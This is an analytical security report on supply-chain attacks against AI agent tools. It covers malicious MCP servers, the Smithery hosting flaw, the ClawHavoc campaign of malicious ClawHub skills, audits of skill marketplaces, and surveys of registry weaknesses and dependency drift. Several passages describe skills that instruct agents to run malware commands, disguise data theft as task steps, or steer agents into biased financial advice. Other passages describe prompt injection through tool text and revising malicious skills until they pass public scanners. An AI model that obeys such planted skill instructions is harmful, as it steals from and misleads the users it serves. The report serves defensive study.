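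The attacker used a popular Claude Code extension as the lure, one that many people would install or update within a few hours. The attack did not depend on the protocol or exploit any flaw in Anthropic's product. Agents contributed earlier in the chain, because stored records of their sessions contained working credentials. A company that keeps such records to train models also keeps whatever its users pasted into a conversation.

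### Fake servers for cryptocurrency traders

In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro described malicious MCP servers hosted on GitHub rather than in a package registry. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (3 December 2026), they posed as tools for traders on two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. Both exchanges award points that can lead to free tokens, and the servers offered to check a user's points and eligibility. To use one, a trader had to copy its code and tell an agent such as Claude or Cursor to run it.

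On Windows, the server then installed a program that stole data and another that watched the clipboard. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, the second program replaced it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses to divert payments. In Apiiro's test on an isolated computer, the server fetched the malware about 18 seconds after it first started, before the agent had called any tool. An approval prompt for a tool call would have come too late, as it would have in the mcp-remote attack.

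The attackers also made the servers easy to find. In 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub, one of their projects came first. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects and judged 1,222 of them, or 93%, to be fake. A bot had made all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. A cautious user might check both stars and recent activity before running unfamiliar software.

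The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, with the first payments in February. This is evidence of theft, but some of the money may have come from other lures the same operation had used on GitHub, so the total does not measure what users of the fake servers lost. Apiiro did not publish the number of victims.

MCP was the lure here too, since the same code could have been in any program a trader agreed to run. But MCP did make the request seem routine, because people who use agents are used to giving them new servers to start and may not think of this as running a stranger's program with access to all their files. Apiiro found no flaw in the agents, and the attack did not depend on planted instructions to the model.

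### How agent tools differ from ordinary packages

These attacks closely resemble earlier ones, and in some respects agent tools are not a special problem for registries. An npm package can run a script during installation, and a local MCP server runs each time the host starts it, so in both cases a stranger's code soon runs with the user's permissions. The main difference is that an ordinary library usually does nothing until a developer writes a program that uses it, whereas a host may start every server on its list whenever the user opens the application. Turning off installation scripts therefore protects agent users less than it protects other developers.

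A larger difference is how attackers get credentials. Shai-Hulud had to search its victims' computers for keys left there for other purposes. Users give an MCP server its keys deliberately, because it can't do its job without them. postmark-mcp needed permission to send email, and it stole messages as it sent them. Scanners and sandboxes usually look for software that reads unusual files or contacts unusual services, and postmark-mcp did neither. Isolating a server protects the rest of the computer, but it can't protect the data that the server needs for its work.

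Unlike npm and PyPI packages, agent tools come with text that the protocol passes to a model, and a malicious publisher could use that text to steer other tools the user has connected. None of the attackers in these cases is reported to have done so. Code that runs on the victim's machine can read files directly and works the same way every time, while a planted instruction may fail if the model ignores it. Prompt injection therefore adds little for an attacker who can already get code installed. It is more useful to someone who can supply text but not code, such as a stranger who files a bug report.

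Even a model that resisted every poisoned description would not have stopped postmark-mcp, the MemTensor malware, the altered extension or the fake trading servers. The evidence so far suggests that criminals who target users of agents rely more on malicious code than on manipulating the model.

### Which registry remedies carry over

Package registries have spent years developing defences, and MCP servers distributed as packages can use most of them. The simplest is a rule that publishers can't replace a released version. npm and PyPI both have this rule, which makes pinning useful. Someone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would never have received the line that copied emails.

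Pinning also blocks fixes. A user who had pinned mcp-remote to version 0.1.15 would have kept its critical flaw until they changed the setting. A pinned server can still change if it loads packages that the user has not pinned. In the Cursor case, version numbers gave no protection, because the altered copies had ordinary ones. Checking the file's hash against the original at Open VSX would have exposed them.

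A provenance record is a signed statement of the source code and build process that produced a package. Such records could have helped with postmark-mcp, because its publisher could not have produced a valid one linking the package to Postmark's own repository. But users would have had to look for the record and treat its absence as a warning, and many genuine packages have none.

Provenance records show where a package came from but not whether its code is harmful, so they offer less protection against an attacker who has already entered the genuine repository. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious release that had a valid npm provenance record. The release contained a worm that ran during installation, stole cloud credentials and could republish itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry.

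Two-factor publishing requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, before someone can release a package. This stops an attacker who has only a stolen password. It could not stop phanpak, who was publishing from his own account. It also does little when software releases packages automatically, because the release process uses a token instead of a code entered by a person. The MemTensor attackers stole such tokens. Tokens that expire within minutes would be less useful to steal, but an attacker who controls the release process can still use it to publish.

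Fast removal matters most against worms. In a hypothetical case where each infected publisher passes a worm to two others within a day, one infection leads to 8 new ones on the third day and 128 on the seventh, so responding on the seventh day instead of the third means dealing with sixteen times as many new infections. Removal often takes longer than this. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a group that had been publishing malicious packages on npm since August 2023. It had released only eight in three years, which may have helped it avoid attention.

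Users can compensate for slow removal by waiting before they install anything new. Some package managers can refuse versions released within the last few days. A three-day wait would have protected against the MemTensor packages and the altered Claude Code extension, which researchers or Cursor identified within hours. It would not have been enough for postmark-mcp, which went unreported for eight days. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions. It works only if someone examines new releases in the meantime, and for popular packages, automated scanners run by security companies now do most of that.

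All these remedies are designed for files that users download from a registry. They work less well for code copied from GitHub, and hardly at all for remote servers.

| Remedy | Package from a registry | Code copied from GitHub | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions that cannot change | Works if the user pins a version | Works if the user keeps to one exact revision | The operator decides what runs |
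| Provenance record | Links the file to its source code | The source is visible, but its author may be unknown | Does not show what is running now |
| Two-factor publishing | Stops some account thefts | Protects only the project owner's account | Can protect the listing, not the server behind it |
| Fast removal | Stops new installations | GitHub can delete the project | Removing the listing leaves existing connections working |

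### Servers that change without a download

With a remote MCP server, a rug pull needs no new download, because the code runs on the operator's computers. If postmark-mcp had been a remote service, its operator could have started copying every customer's emails one afternoon and stopped that evening.

Such an attack would also have been much harder to discover. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp because its behaviour changed in version 1.0.16, and anyone with a copy of that version can still find the line responsible. With a remote server, outsiders have no earlier version to compare. Customers might have found the hidden recipient in the logs of their own Postmark accounts, but only if they had looked. A service that reads data and sends nothing through the customer's account might leave no such trace.

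Remote servers avoid some of the dangers in these cases. Their code doesn't run on the user's computer, so it can't search the disk for keys, watch the clipboard or add a login for an attacker. Shai-Hulud spread by collecting publishing tokens from the machines where it ran, and a remote server would have access only to the tokens users had given it. An honest operator that discovers malware can also remove it for every customer at once.

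The choice between the two therefore depends largely on who the operator is. A company such as Postmark already handles its customers' email, so using a remote server that it runs adds little exposure. An unknown company offering the same function would receive the customer's emails and the key to the account, and no registry could verify what it did with them.

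## Hosting services and skill marketplaces: Smithery and ClawHub

People who use agent tools often depend on an intermediary that neither wrote the tool nor owns the service it connects to. Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, also runs servers that other people wrote. ClawHub is the marketplace for skills that strangers write for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. In June 2025 researchers found a flaw at Smithery that gave them control of thousands of servers. Smithery fixed it before any known attack, but attackers targeted ClawHub within weeks of its launch.

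### The build fault at Smithery

GitGuardian, a security company, described the Smithery fault in October 2025. A developer who wanted Smithery to host a server supplied the code through GitHub, along with a settings file. Smithery built the code into a package it could run. One setting named the folder to build from, and Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the developer's project.

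GitGuardian submitted a test project with a setting that pointed outside the project, and the build included files from Smithery's build machine. One file contained a login token for Fly.io, the cloud company that hosted Smithery's servers. The build machine needed the token only to store finished packages. But Fly.io uses the same type of token for storing packages and controlling machines, and this one allowed both.

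The token gave access to 3,243 apps. Most were MCP servers, and some were part of Smithery's own systems. GitGuardian could run commands on them with full administrator rights. To show what an attacker could gain, it recorded the traffic reaching one server and found an access key for the search company Brave in a client's request. GitGuardian concluded that an attacker could have collected keys from thousands of customers for hundreds of services. It counted the apps directly but inferred the number of customers. Some servers may have had no users, and some users may have had several servers.

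GitGuardian reported the vulnerability on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the exposed token and partly fixed the vulnerability the next day, then completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but did not say how long it had existed or which records had been checked, so someone could have exploited it earlier.

### Why one host's credentials outweigh one server's code

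A flaw in one server's code exposes the people who use that server. To reach 3,000 servers that way, an attacker would need to find a flaw in each, or one in code they shared. Anyone holding Smithery's token could run commands on the machines hosting the servers, however well the servers' code was written.

The damage could also have spread beyond Smithery, because customers had to give its hosted servers the keys to other companies' services. According to GitGuardian, most of the servers used fixed, long-lasting keys instead of OAuth, which MCP's guidance recommends. If an intruder had copied a Brave key on 12 June, it would have kept working after Smithery's repair until the customer cancelled it.

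Short-lived OAuth tokens with narrow permissions would have reduced this risk but not removed it. GitGuardian cites the 2025 breach of the software company Salesloft, in which attackers used OAuth credentials that Salesloft held to get into its customers' systems.

An intruder at Smithery could also have changed the servers' responses and used them to deliver prompt injections. Users would still have seen the same servers under the same names. Smithery could easily have limited these risks by giving the build machine a token that could only store packages.

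### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub by supplying a single file of instructions, according to the security analysis *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The marketplace did not verify publishers' identities.

Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi announced the results on 1 February in a post written in the voice of the OpenClaw agent that had helped with the audit. A human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding.

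The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation and offered something useful. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names resembled that of ClawHub's own program. The documentation included instructions to install another program first. These led Windows users to a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open, and Mac users to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The Windows program recorded keystrokes, and the Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

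Koi describes users who follow these instructions themselves, while Unit 42 describes skills that directed the agent to run the command. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found both approaches in the campaign. An agent is easy to persuade because its job is to follow the skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, explains that a skill can present a harmful step as progress on the user's task, such as reading stored passwords to set up a login or collecting private files to gather background. In tool poisoning, hidden text competes with the user's request, but here the user has chosen to load the instructions, so the agent has less reason to doubt them.

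Some skills worked without the fake helper program. Koi found two with working code for searching a prediction market, but running an ordinary search in either one also gave the attacker control of the computer. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent out the contents of an OpenClaw settings file. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that changed how the agent started, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

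### What the audit counts measure

Later audits produced very different totals. The largest ClawHub study, *ClawHub Security Signals*, covers 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. Koc, Erichsen and their co-authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which supply parts of the scanning system the study examines. The table also includes counts by the security team Antiy CERT (cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*), Bitdefender (cited by Unit 42) and Cisco (cited in *SKILLLITE*, a 2026 paper on detecting malicious skills).

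| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Early February | Bitdefender | not given | not given | about 17% |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | at least 1,184 | not given | not given |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| March | Cisco | over 800 | not given | roughly 20% |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% |

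Cisco's two figures are hard to reconcile with Koi's. If 800 malicious skills were a fifth of ClawHub, the marketplace had about 4,000 skills, but Koi had already counted more than 10,700 in February. Cisco may have combined a later count of malicious skills with an earlier count of all skills. Antiy CERT's total is higher than the one Koi published eleven days later, perhaps because Antiy CERT included skills that ClawHub had already deleted.

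The fall from 11.9% to 0.3% is not a reliable measure of how ClawHub's safety changed. Yomtov confirmed Koi's original findings by hand, while an automated review produced the May verdicts, and Koc and colleagues say their figures are not an estimate of how common malicious skills are. The May data also covers only skills still public after months of deletions. The marketplace had grown 24-fold, so even an unchanged number of malicious skills would have been a much smaller share.

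Counts of malicious skills also overstate the number of attackers. Antiy CERT traced its 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counting a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name. The researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, so 76 is not a complete count. The share of skills that are malicious may be lower outside ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious from their behaviour.

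None of these audits counted victims. Download figures are a poor substitute, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated theirs to make their skills appear above legitimate ones. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had copied existing skills and added credential-stealing code later, so many of those downloads may have been harmless versions.

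### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub began scanning within days of Koi's announcement. VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google, reported on 2 February in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. Later that month, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), VirusTotal began checking every skill uploaded to ClawHub. The marketplace blocked skills that VirusTotal rated malicious, added a warning to those it rated suspicious, and rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw told users that the scanning was "not a silver bullet".

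Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two, published on 17 May, delivered Mac malware through the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third contained so much filler that scanners might skip it because of its size. JFrog had publicly described that skill in March, but it could still be downloaded in mid-May.

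The other two harmed people without any conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The agent fetched the list of products from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the advice without editing the skill. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new coin, which the skill's operator bought first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

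*Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports on skills with names that falsely suggested they were official. According to *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a Chinese news notice from DoNews, the security company Manifold Security found 23 such skills among 1,508 and saw no sign of malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June, the day Manifold published its findings, and removed all 23 skills within two days.

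ClawHub also added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's description and its behavior. An AI model then uses these findings, along with those of VirusTotal and a simpler code scanner, to label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw said in June that every skill goes through this process before publication, and that each one now has a Skill Card that lists its publisher and capabilities.

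By late November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub was still open to any publisher but had more ways to act against abuse. Users could report a skill, companies could claim their own names, and staff could hide a publisher's listings during an investigation. Software checked publishers daily for signs of abuse and could warn them, then automatically restrict their accounts. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still advised users that a "Pass" was not a guarantee.

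### Why code scanners miss plain language

A traditional virus scanner compares files with known malware or searches them for suspicious code. Most ClawHavoc skills contained no malware, only a sentence telling the reader to get a program from somewhere else, and many legitimate skills contain a similar sentence. The commission-earning adviser was even harder to detect, because recommending a product through a link is normal for software. It was deceptive only because users expected impartial advice.

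SkillSpector checks a skill's instructions as well as its code, but it has to judge whether the skill's behaviour fits its purpose. A legitimate skill that emails meeting notes to a colleague sends private data off the computer, as a skill built to steal data would. SkillSpector warned about data leaving the computer for 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub labelled clean and 3.9% of those it labelled suspicious, so this warning barely separates the two groups. Warnings about dangerous code were about seven times as common among the suspicious skills as among the clean ones.

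Koc and colleagues found that the three scanners seldom flagged the same skills. One scanner alone accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three. The low overlap is a good reason to use several scanners, but it doesn't show which of them was right. The final labels can't be used to settle that, because an AI model produced them after reading the scanners' results.

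One of the study's best-known comparisons is also misleading, because it counts missing scans as failures to flag a skill. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. OpenClaw presented this as a sign that the two tools detect different risks. However, SkillSpector had returned no result for 192 of these skills, and it flagged all 14 that it had results for. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the 6.8% about how well SkillSpector detects malware.

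False alarms may be the larger practical problem. SkillSpector raised a warning for almost half of all skills, including about a third of those that ClawHub labelled clean. There were about 124 suspicious skills for every malicious one. One suspicious skill was a genuine remote control for Roku televisions, made by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It could also take commands through channels its description did not properly disclose. Users who see this many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

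*Inside the Skill Market* (2026), an academic study of skills for software engineering, suggests that much of the problem is careless writing. It used ClawHub's ratings from 26 June, which cover five aspects of each skill. Installation methods had the best results, with no reported issue in 68% of the skills. Many skills had vague instructions or asked for more access than seemed reasonable. Loosely written honest skills make malicious ones harder to recognise, because excessive permissions no longer stand out.

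### OX Security's test submissions

MCP registries have a similar weakness. OX Security reports in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that it submitted a "malicious trial balloon" to 11 MCP registries and nine accepted it. The test was part of the same April 2026 research that criticised the official SDKs.

The result shows that a stranger could get a listing in most of the registries OX tried, which helps an attacker because a listing makes an unknown server look more trustworthy. OX's summary does not describe what the submission contained, so it is unclear whether the nine would also accept working malware. If the submission was a harmless placeholder, a scanner that looks for harmful code should have passed it, and a registry open to all publishers is supposed to accept newcomers.

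The test is stronger evidence if the submission contained something a reviewer should have questioned, such as a false company name or code that ran an unexplained command. The summary also doesn't say whether anyone installed the server, or whether the registries would have removed it after a complaint. OX describes the registries as "poisoned", but a listing does no harm until someone installs or connects to the server. A better test would be to submit matched pairs of servers, one ordinary and one with a clear warning sign, and compare how often registries accepted each.

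OX advises people to use official directories, such as GitHub's MCP registry. This would help against lookalike names if the directory verifies its publishers.

### Comparing a marketplace's defences

Verifying publishers' identities would probably have been the most effective defense against ClawHavoc. Twelve accounts could publish 1,184 skills because publishing required only a free, week-old account, and nothing distinguished these accounts from those of honest newcomers. An identity check, or a limit on how many skills a new account may publish, would have made the campaign slower and more expensive. But an identity check would also discourage hobbyists who prefer to stay anonymous, and it would not stop an attacker who takes over a real developer's account.

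Human review before listing could catch a fake prerequisite that a virus scanner misses, but OpenClaw says its scanners process thousands of publications a day. Reviewing 2,000 a day at 15 minutes each would take more than 60 full-time reviewers. ClawHub could more easily review the first skill from each new publisher, or any skill that suddenly becomes popular. Even a careful reviewer can't check material that a skill will later fetch from the publisher's website.

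Automated scanning is the only one of these defences that can cover every skill every day, but attackers can test against it. OpenClaw has released its scanning software to the public, and the documentation on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of Go software, lists a setting that matches the checks ClawHub uses. Honest publishers can use the software to fix problems before they submit a skill, and outside researchers can improve it, but an attacker can also use it to keep revising a malicious skill until it passes.

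Scanning has failed on other marketplaces too. In November 2026, AIR Security described a campaign that had been publishing fake copies of popular coding skills since July to install a password stealer on Windows. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one copy had passed three security scans and was still on the marketplace skills.sh. The copy ran a genuine, correctly signed program, which then loaded the attacker's file.

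As with packages, removing a skill's listing leaves installed copies in place. Koi released Clawdex, which checks installed skills against Koi's list of malicious ones, but users have to install it first, and it misses malicious skills that aren't on the list. Clawdex is itself a skill, and by mid-February Koi had found malicious skills that posed as security scanners. Deleting an installed skill may not be enough either, because deletion doesn't recover stolen passwords, and Unit 42 found that some early skills scheduled their malware to keep running after the user removed them.

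### Removing a threat for everyone at once

The best argument for central operators is that they can act quickly for all their users. Smithery fixed the fault on every hosted server within two days of GitGuardian's report, and no customer had to install anything. If those customers had each run a faulty server themselves, some would probably still be running it. ClawHub removed the 23 falsely named skills just as quickly. By contrast, more than a dozen products each needed their own fix for unsafe use of the MCP SDKs.

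This power is useful only if the operator knows about the threat and acts. The skill that JFrog described in March was still on ClawHub two months later, although a single deletion would have stopped new downloads for everyone. Deletion also doesn't remove copies outside the marketplace. In the coding-skill campaign, the attacker's original account was gone, but AIR Security still counted 487 public repositories with the malicious files on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were copies of the kind GitHub users can make with one click, and another 20 belonged to real developers and had received the files through a stolen access token.

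A host has an advantage here because it runs the code on its own machines. A marketplace could gain some of this advantage if the agent regularly checked for withdrawn skills and disabled them. Users would then have to trust the marketplace to disable software on their computers, and anyone who stole its credentials could disable legitimate skills, including those that protect the user.

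## What surveys of MCP servers found

Several researchers have examined MCP servers in bulk to try to measure how common the weaknesses behind individual incidents are. Their headline rates range from 0% to 100%, mostly because the studies examined different servers and counted different things as flaws.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a census of the official MCP registry with a scanner, then checked by hand how often the scanner was wrong about each kind of weakness. The other surveys did this checking only in part or not at all.

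### The registry census

In August 2026 Kraishan downloaded all 21,643 entries in the registry, which covered 72,606 published versions. An entry records where to find a server but does not contain its code. About 79% of the entries linked to a GitHub repository, though 2,548 of those links were dead. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the registry, and excluded the others instead of assuming they were safe.

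A scanner searched this code for 31 patterns that suggest one of eight kinds of weakness. It read no more than 40 files per repository and never ran a server. It flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%) for at least one weakness and 1,599 (11.1%) for at least one that Kraishan classed as high severity.

A matching pattern suggests a weakness but doesn't prove one. For example, a scanner can detect that a server starts other programs, but often not whether an outsider can influence which ones. Kraishan examined 294 flagged findings, 42 for each kind of weakness the scanner had reported, to find out how often the findings were correct. The other 120 of the study's 414 manual checks covered files in which the scanner had flagged nothing.

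Researchers call the share of flagged findings that prove to be real the scanner's precision. Of the 42 findings of unauthenticated exposure, 30 were real, a precision of 0.71. Multiplying the flagged rate by the precision removes the expected false alarms:

9.57% flagged × 0.71 precision ≈ 6.8% of scanned servers

The same correction barely changes some of the other rates and removes most of others.

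| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts connections without authentication | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Leaves the versions of its dependencies open | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetches addresses without checking them (SSRF) | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Passes a caller's credential on to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Handles passwords or keys unsafely | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
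| Has broader permissions than it needs | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Lets outsiders inject commands or code | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | no findings to check | no findings to correct |

In the raw figures, command injection looks more common than passing on a caller's credential. After correction it is only a third as common.

Four of the eight kinds count as high severity: unauthenticated exposure, forwarded credentials, command injection and tool poisoning. Together their corrected rate is roughly 7.6%, and about nine tenths of that comes from unauthenticated exposure. (The paper's conclusion states that one scanned server in nine exposes an unauthenticated surface, but one in nine is the uncorrected rate for any high-severity finding.)

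Kraishan presents the corrected rates as slight underestimates, but the true rates may be considerably higher. The manual check found real problems, both forwarded credentials, in 2 of the 120 unflagged files. That is 1.7% of files, and the scanner read about 19 files per repository on average. If missed problems were spread evenly, roughly a quarter of repositories would contain at least one. Two files are far too few to establish this, and the study's own margin of error gives a range of 9% to 68%. Missed problems probably also cluster in badly written projects, which would reduce the number of repositories affected. One person did all the labelling, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed.

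Even a real finding does not mean that an attacker can reach the server. For unauthenticated exposure, the scanner looked for code that accepts connections from any network, lets scripts on any website send requests, or turns authentication off, but some operators may run such a server behind a firewall or a separate login system. Kraishan traces most of these findings to the defaults in common templates and libraries. If that is right, safer defaults could prevent many of the flaws in new servers.

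### Tool poisoning and popularity

The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan's 95% upper bound on the share of poisoned servers is 0.027%, or about four servers. That bound assumes the scanner could read every server's tool descriptions, but it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories. With 4,238 as the sample size, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.09%. Both bounds cover only overt instructions like those in published demonstrations, since pattern matching would miss disguised ones.

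Two other surveys did flag some servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 listings from six registries in mid-2025 and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. Most were deliberate demonstrations, such as a vulnerable server written for teaching, and five merely instructed the model to call another tool. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) flagged a much larger share, 11% of 414 servers on the public internet (47 servers). But its category also includes servers whose tool list changes during a session without notice, which can happen for harmless reasons, and Padilla had not yet measured how often the automated tests were wrong. The 11% is therefore weak evidence against the census, which suggests that overt poisoning is very rare in the official registry.

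The census gives little reason to judge a server by its popularity. Across all scanned servers, the number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings (0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1). Popular servers tend to have more code, though, which gives a scanner more to flag. When Kraishan allowed for code size and age, popularity seemed to help. The odds of a high-severity finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for a similar server with no stars. But all the visible signs together, including recent maintenance and a licence, explained very little of the variation between servers.

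Kraishan also sorted the servers by popularity into ten equal groups. The most popular group had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, 7.5%, and the second-least popular had the highest, 18.6%. About half the servers have no stars, so the second-least popular group must consist of servers tied at zero and can't differ in popularity from the group below it. This rules out the explanation Kraishan suggests, that servers in the second-least popular group may be visible enough for people to use but not for anyone to review.

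### Silent drift

Because a scan describes servers on only one day, Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Just over half (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or network addresses at some point. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent: the server's identifiers stayed the same while the content or destination behind them changed.

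Most of the silent changes are less alarming than they sound. About 90% of the servers with a silent change had altered their registry description, a summary of at most 100 characters that is separate from the tool descriptions the model receives. Any rewording counts as a change, even a corrected spelling mistake.

A more serious kind of drift affected 370 servers, which kept their registry name while their remote address changed to a different host name, the part of an address that identifies the machine. Requests to these servers, and any credentials they carry, now go to a different machine. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 was malicious and thinks most were routine migrations, as when a company changes its hosting provider. They make up 4.2% of the servers with several versions. The share is higher among servers that could have moved this way, because only about 36% of version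 records list a remote address. In the registry, a rug pull would look exactly like a migration, and the protocol doesn't notify users of either.

The registry's 72,606 version records also contain no tool definitions, so a server can change what its tools do, or the descriptions of them it sends to the model, without the change appearing in the registry. The drift figures therefore omit the changes that would matter most to an agent.

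Servers with a silent change had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both are signs of careless maintenance. If so, silent changes could serve as an easy-to-check warning for anyone who can't inspect the code. However, the comparison did not control for age or code size, both of which are associated with more findings, so part of the link may exist only because projects with silent changes tend to be older and larger.

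Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, took 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days, ending in July 2026, and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their entry and about 25% did. Kraishan's figure of 51.1% is higher largely because it covers only servers with at least two versions, and a change can't be detected from a single version. The 4,547 servers that changed in Kraishan's data make up 21% of all 21,643 entries, which is close to Bharti's 25%, although the two studies cover different periods and define a change slightly differently.

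Daily rates of change can also lead to overestimates of how many servers change over a month. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries in Bharti's data changed, but after 30 days 11.9% had changed, because the same servers kept changing. If each day's changes had fallen on servers at random, the share would have been about 36%. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

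Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and none of the new arrivals, which change most. Bharti recommends reviewing a description again whenever its hash changes, which would mean about 39 reviews a day for the whole registry. A periodic check of every entry would cover the rest. In Bharti's scanner, 747 of 18,543 verdicts (4%) concerned text that the publisher had since replaced, and about half of those were already out of date when the scanner issued them.

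In some registries, the owner behind a name can change. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose GitHub account no longer existed and another 304 whose owner had renamed the account. In both cases, a stranger could claim the old name and control what the listing pointed to. Li and Gao did not report that anyone had done so.

### Pinned servers that still changed

Pinning a server to one release guards against some of this drift, but its dependencies can still change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the network security company Corelight. On an administrator's computer in Corelight's lab, a pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration never changed. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP SDK and a cryptography library.

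The change came from the launcher, a program that downloads and runs a Python server from a single line of configuration. For one server, the developers had published a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but the launcher did not use it. Each time the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions were available in the package registry. The agent started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored copy, but the computer still held 19 builds of the same release.

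Corelight did not report malicious code in any of these builds, but each rebuild could have pulled in a hijacked package. Such a package could have done a lot of damage because the computer's MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. The recommended instructions for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every start, installation or build. This weakness may be common, but the 35 servers were not a random sample, so the share may differ elsewhere. After Corelight told the people responsible, a company that runs an exchange for agents began checking submissions for the problem, and one vendor started to repackage its server.

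Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each to one revision of the code, installed it once from a lock file, started it without the launcher and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and their installed packages always matched the original list. Freezing is supposed to do this, so the result mainly confirms that Corelight had blocked every way new packages were arriving.

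Freezing a server's code keeps out fixes as well as unexpected changes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of the 40 were important for security. James Lagermann, who found the problem, said the servers he maintains are checked every night for known vulnerabilities, and any affected server is updated the next morning.

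### Abandoned servers

A server can also be stable because nobody maintains it. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes a pattern that security researchers at Glow Labs call MCPhantom. When a developer asks a coding agent to set up an MCP server for GitHub, the agent has to choose a package. In one session, it chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead of GitHub's own server. The maintainers had archived the old server's repository with a notice that it would receive no security updates.

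Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. It concluded that in 98% of them, the agent had probably taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package. How often agents install or suggest abandoned servers overall is unknown.

Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the server start any program on the computer, and a user who has already allowed web browsing might not be asked for approval again. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because the server had been archived since May 2025. Glow Labs had seen no exploitation. The abandoned packages it counted had 17.3 million downloads from npm after July 2025. Downloads overstate the number of users,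 but five of the packages were still among npm's 100 most popular for MCP.

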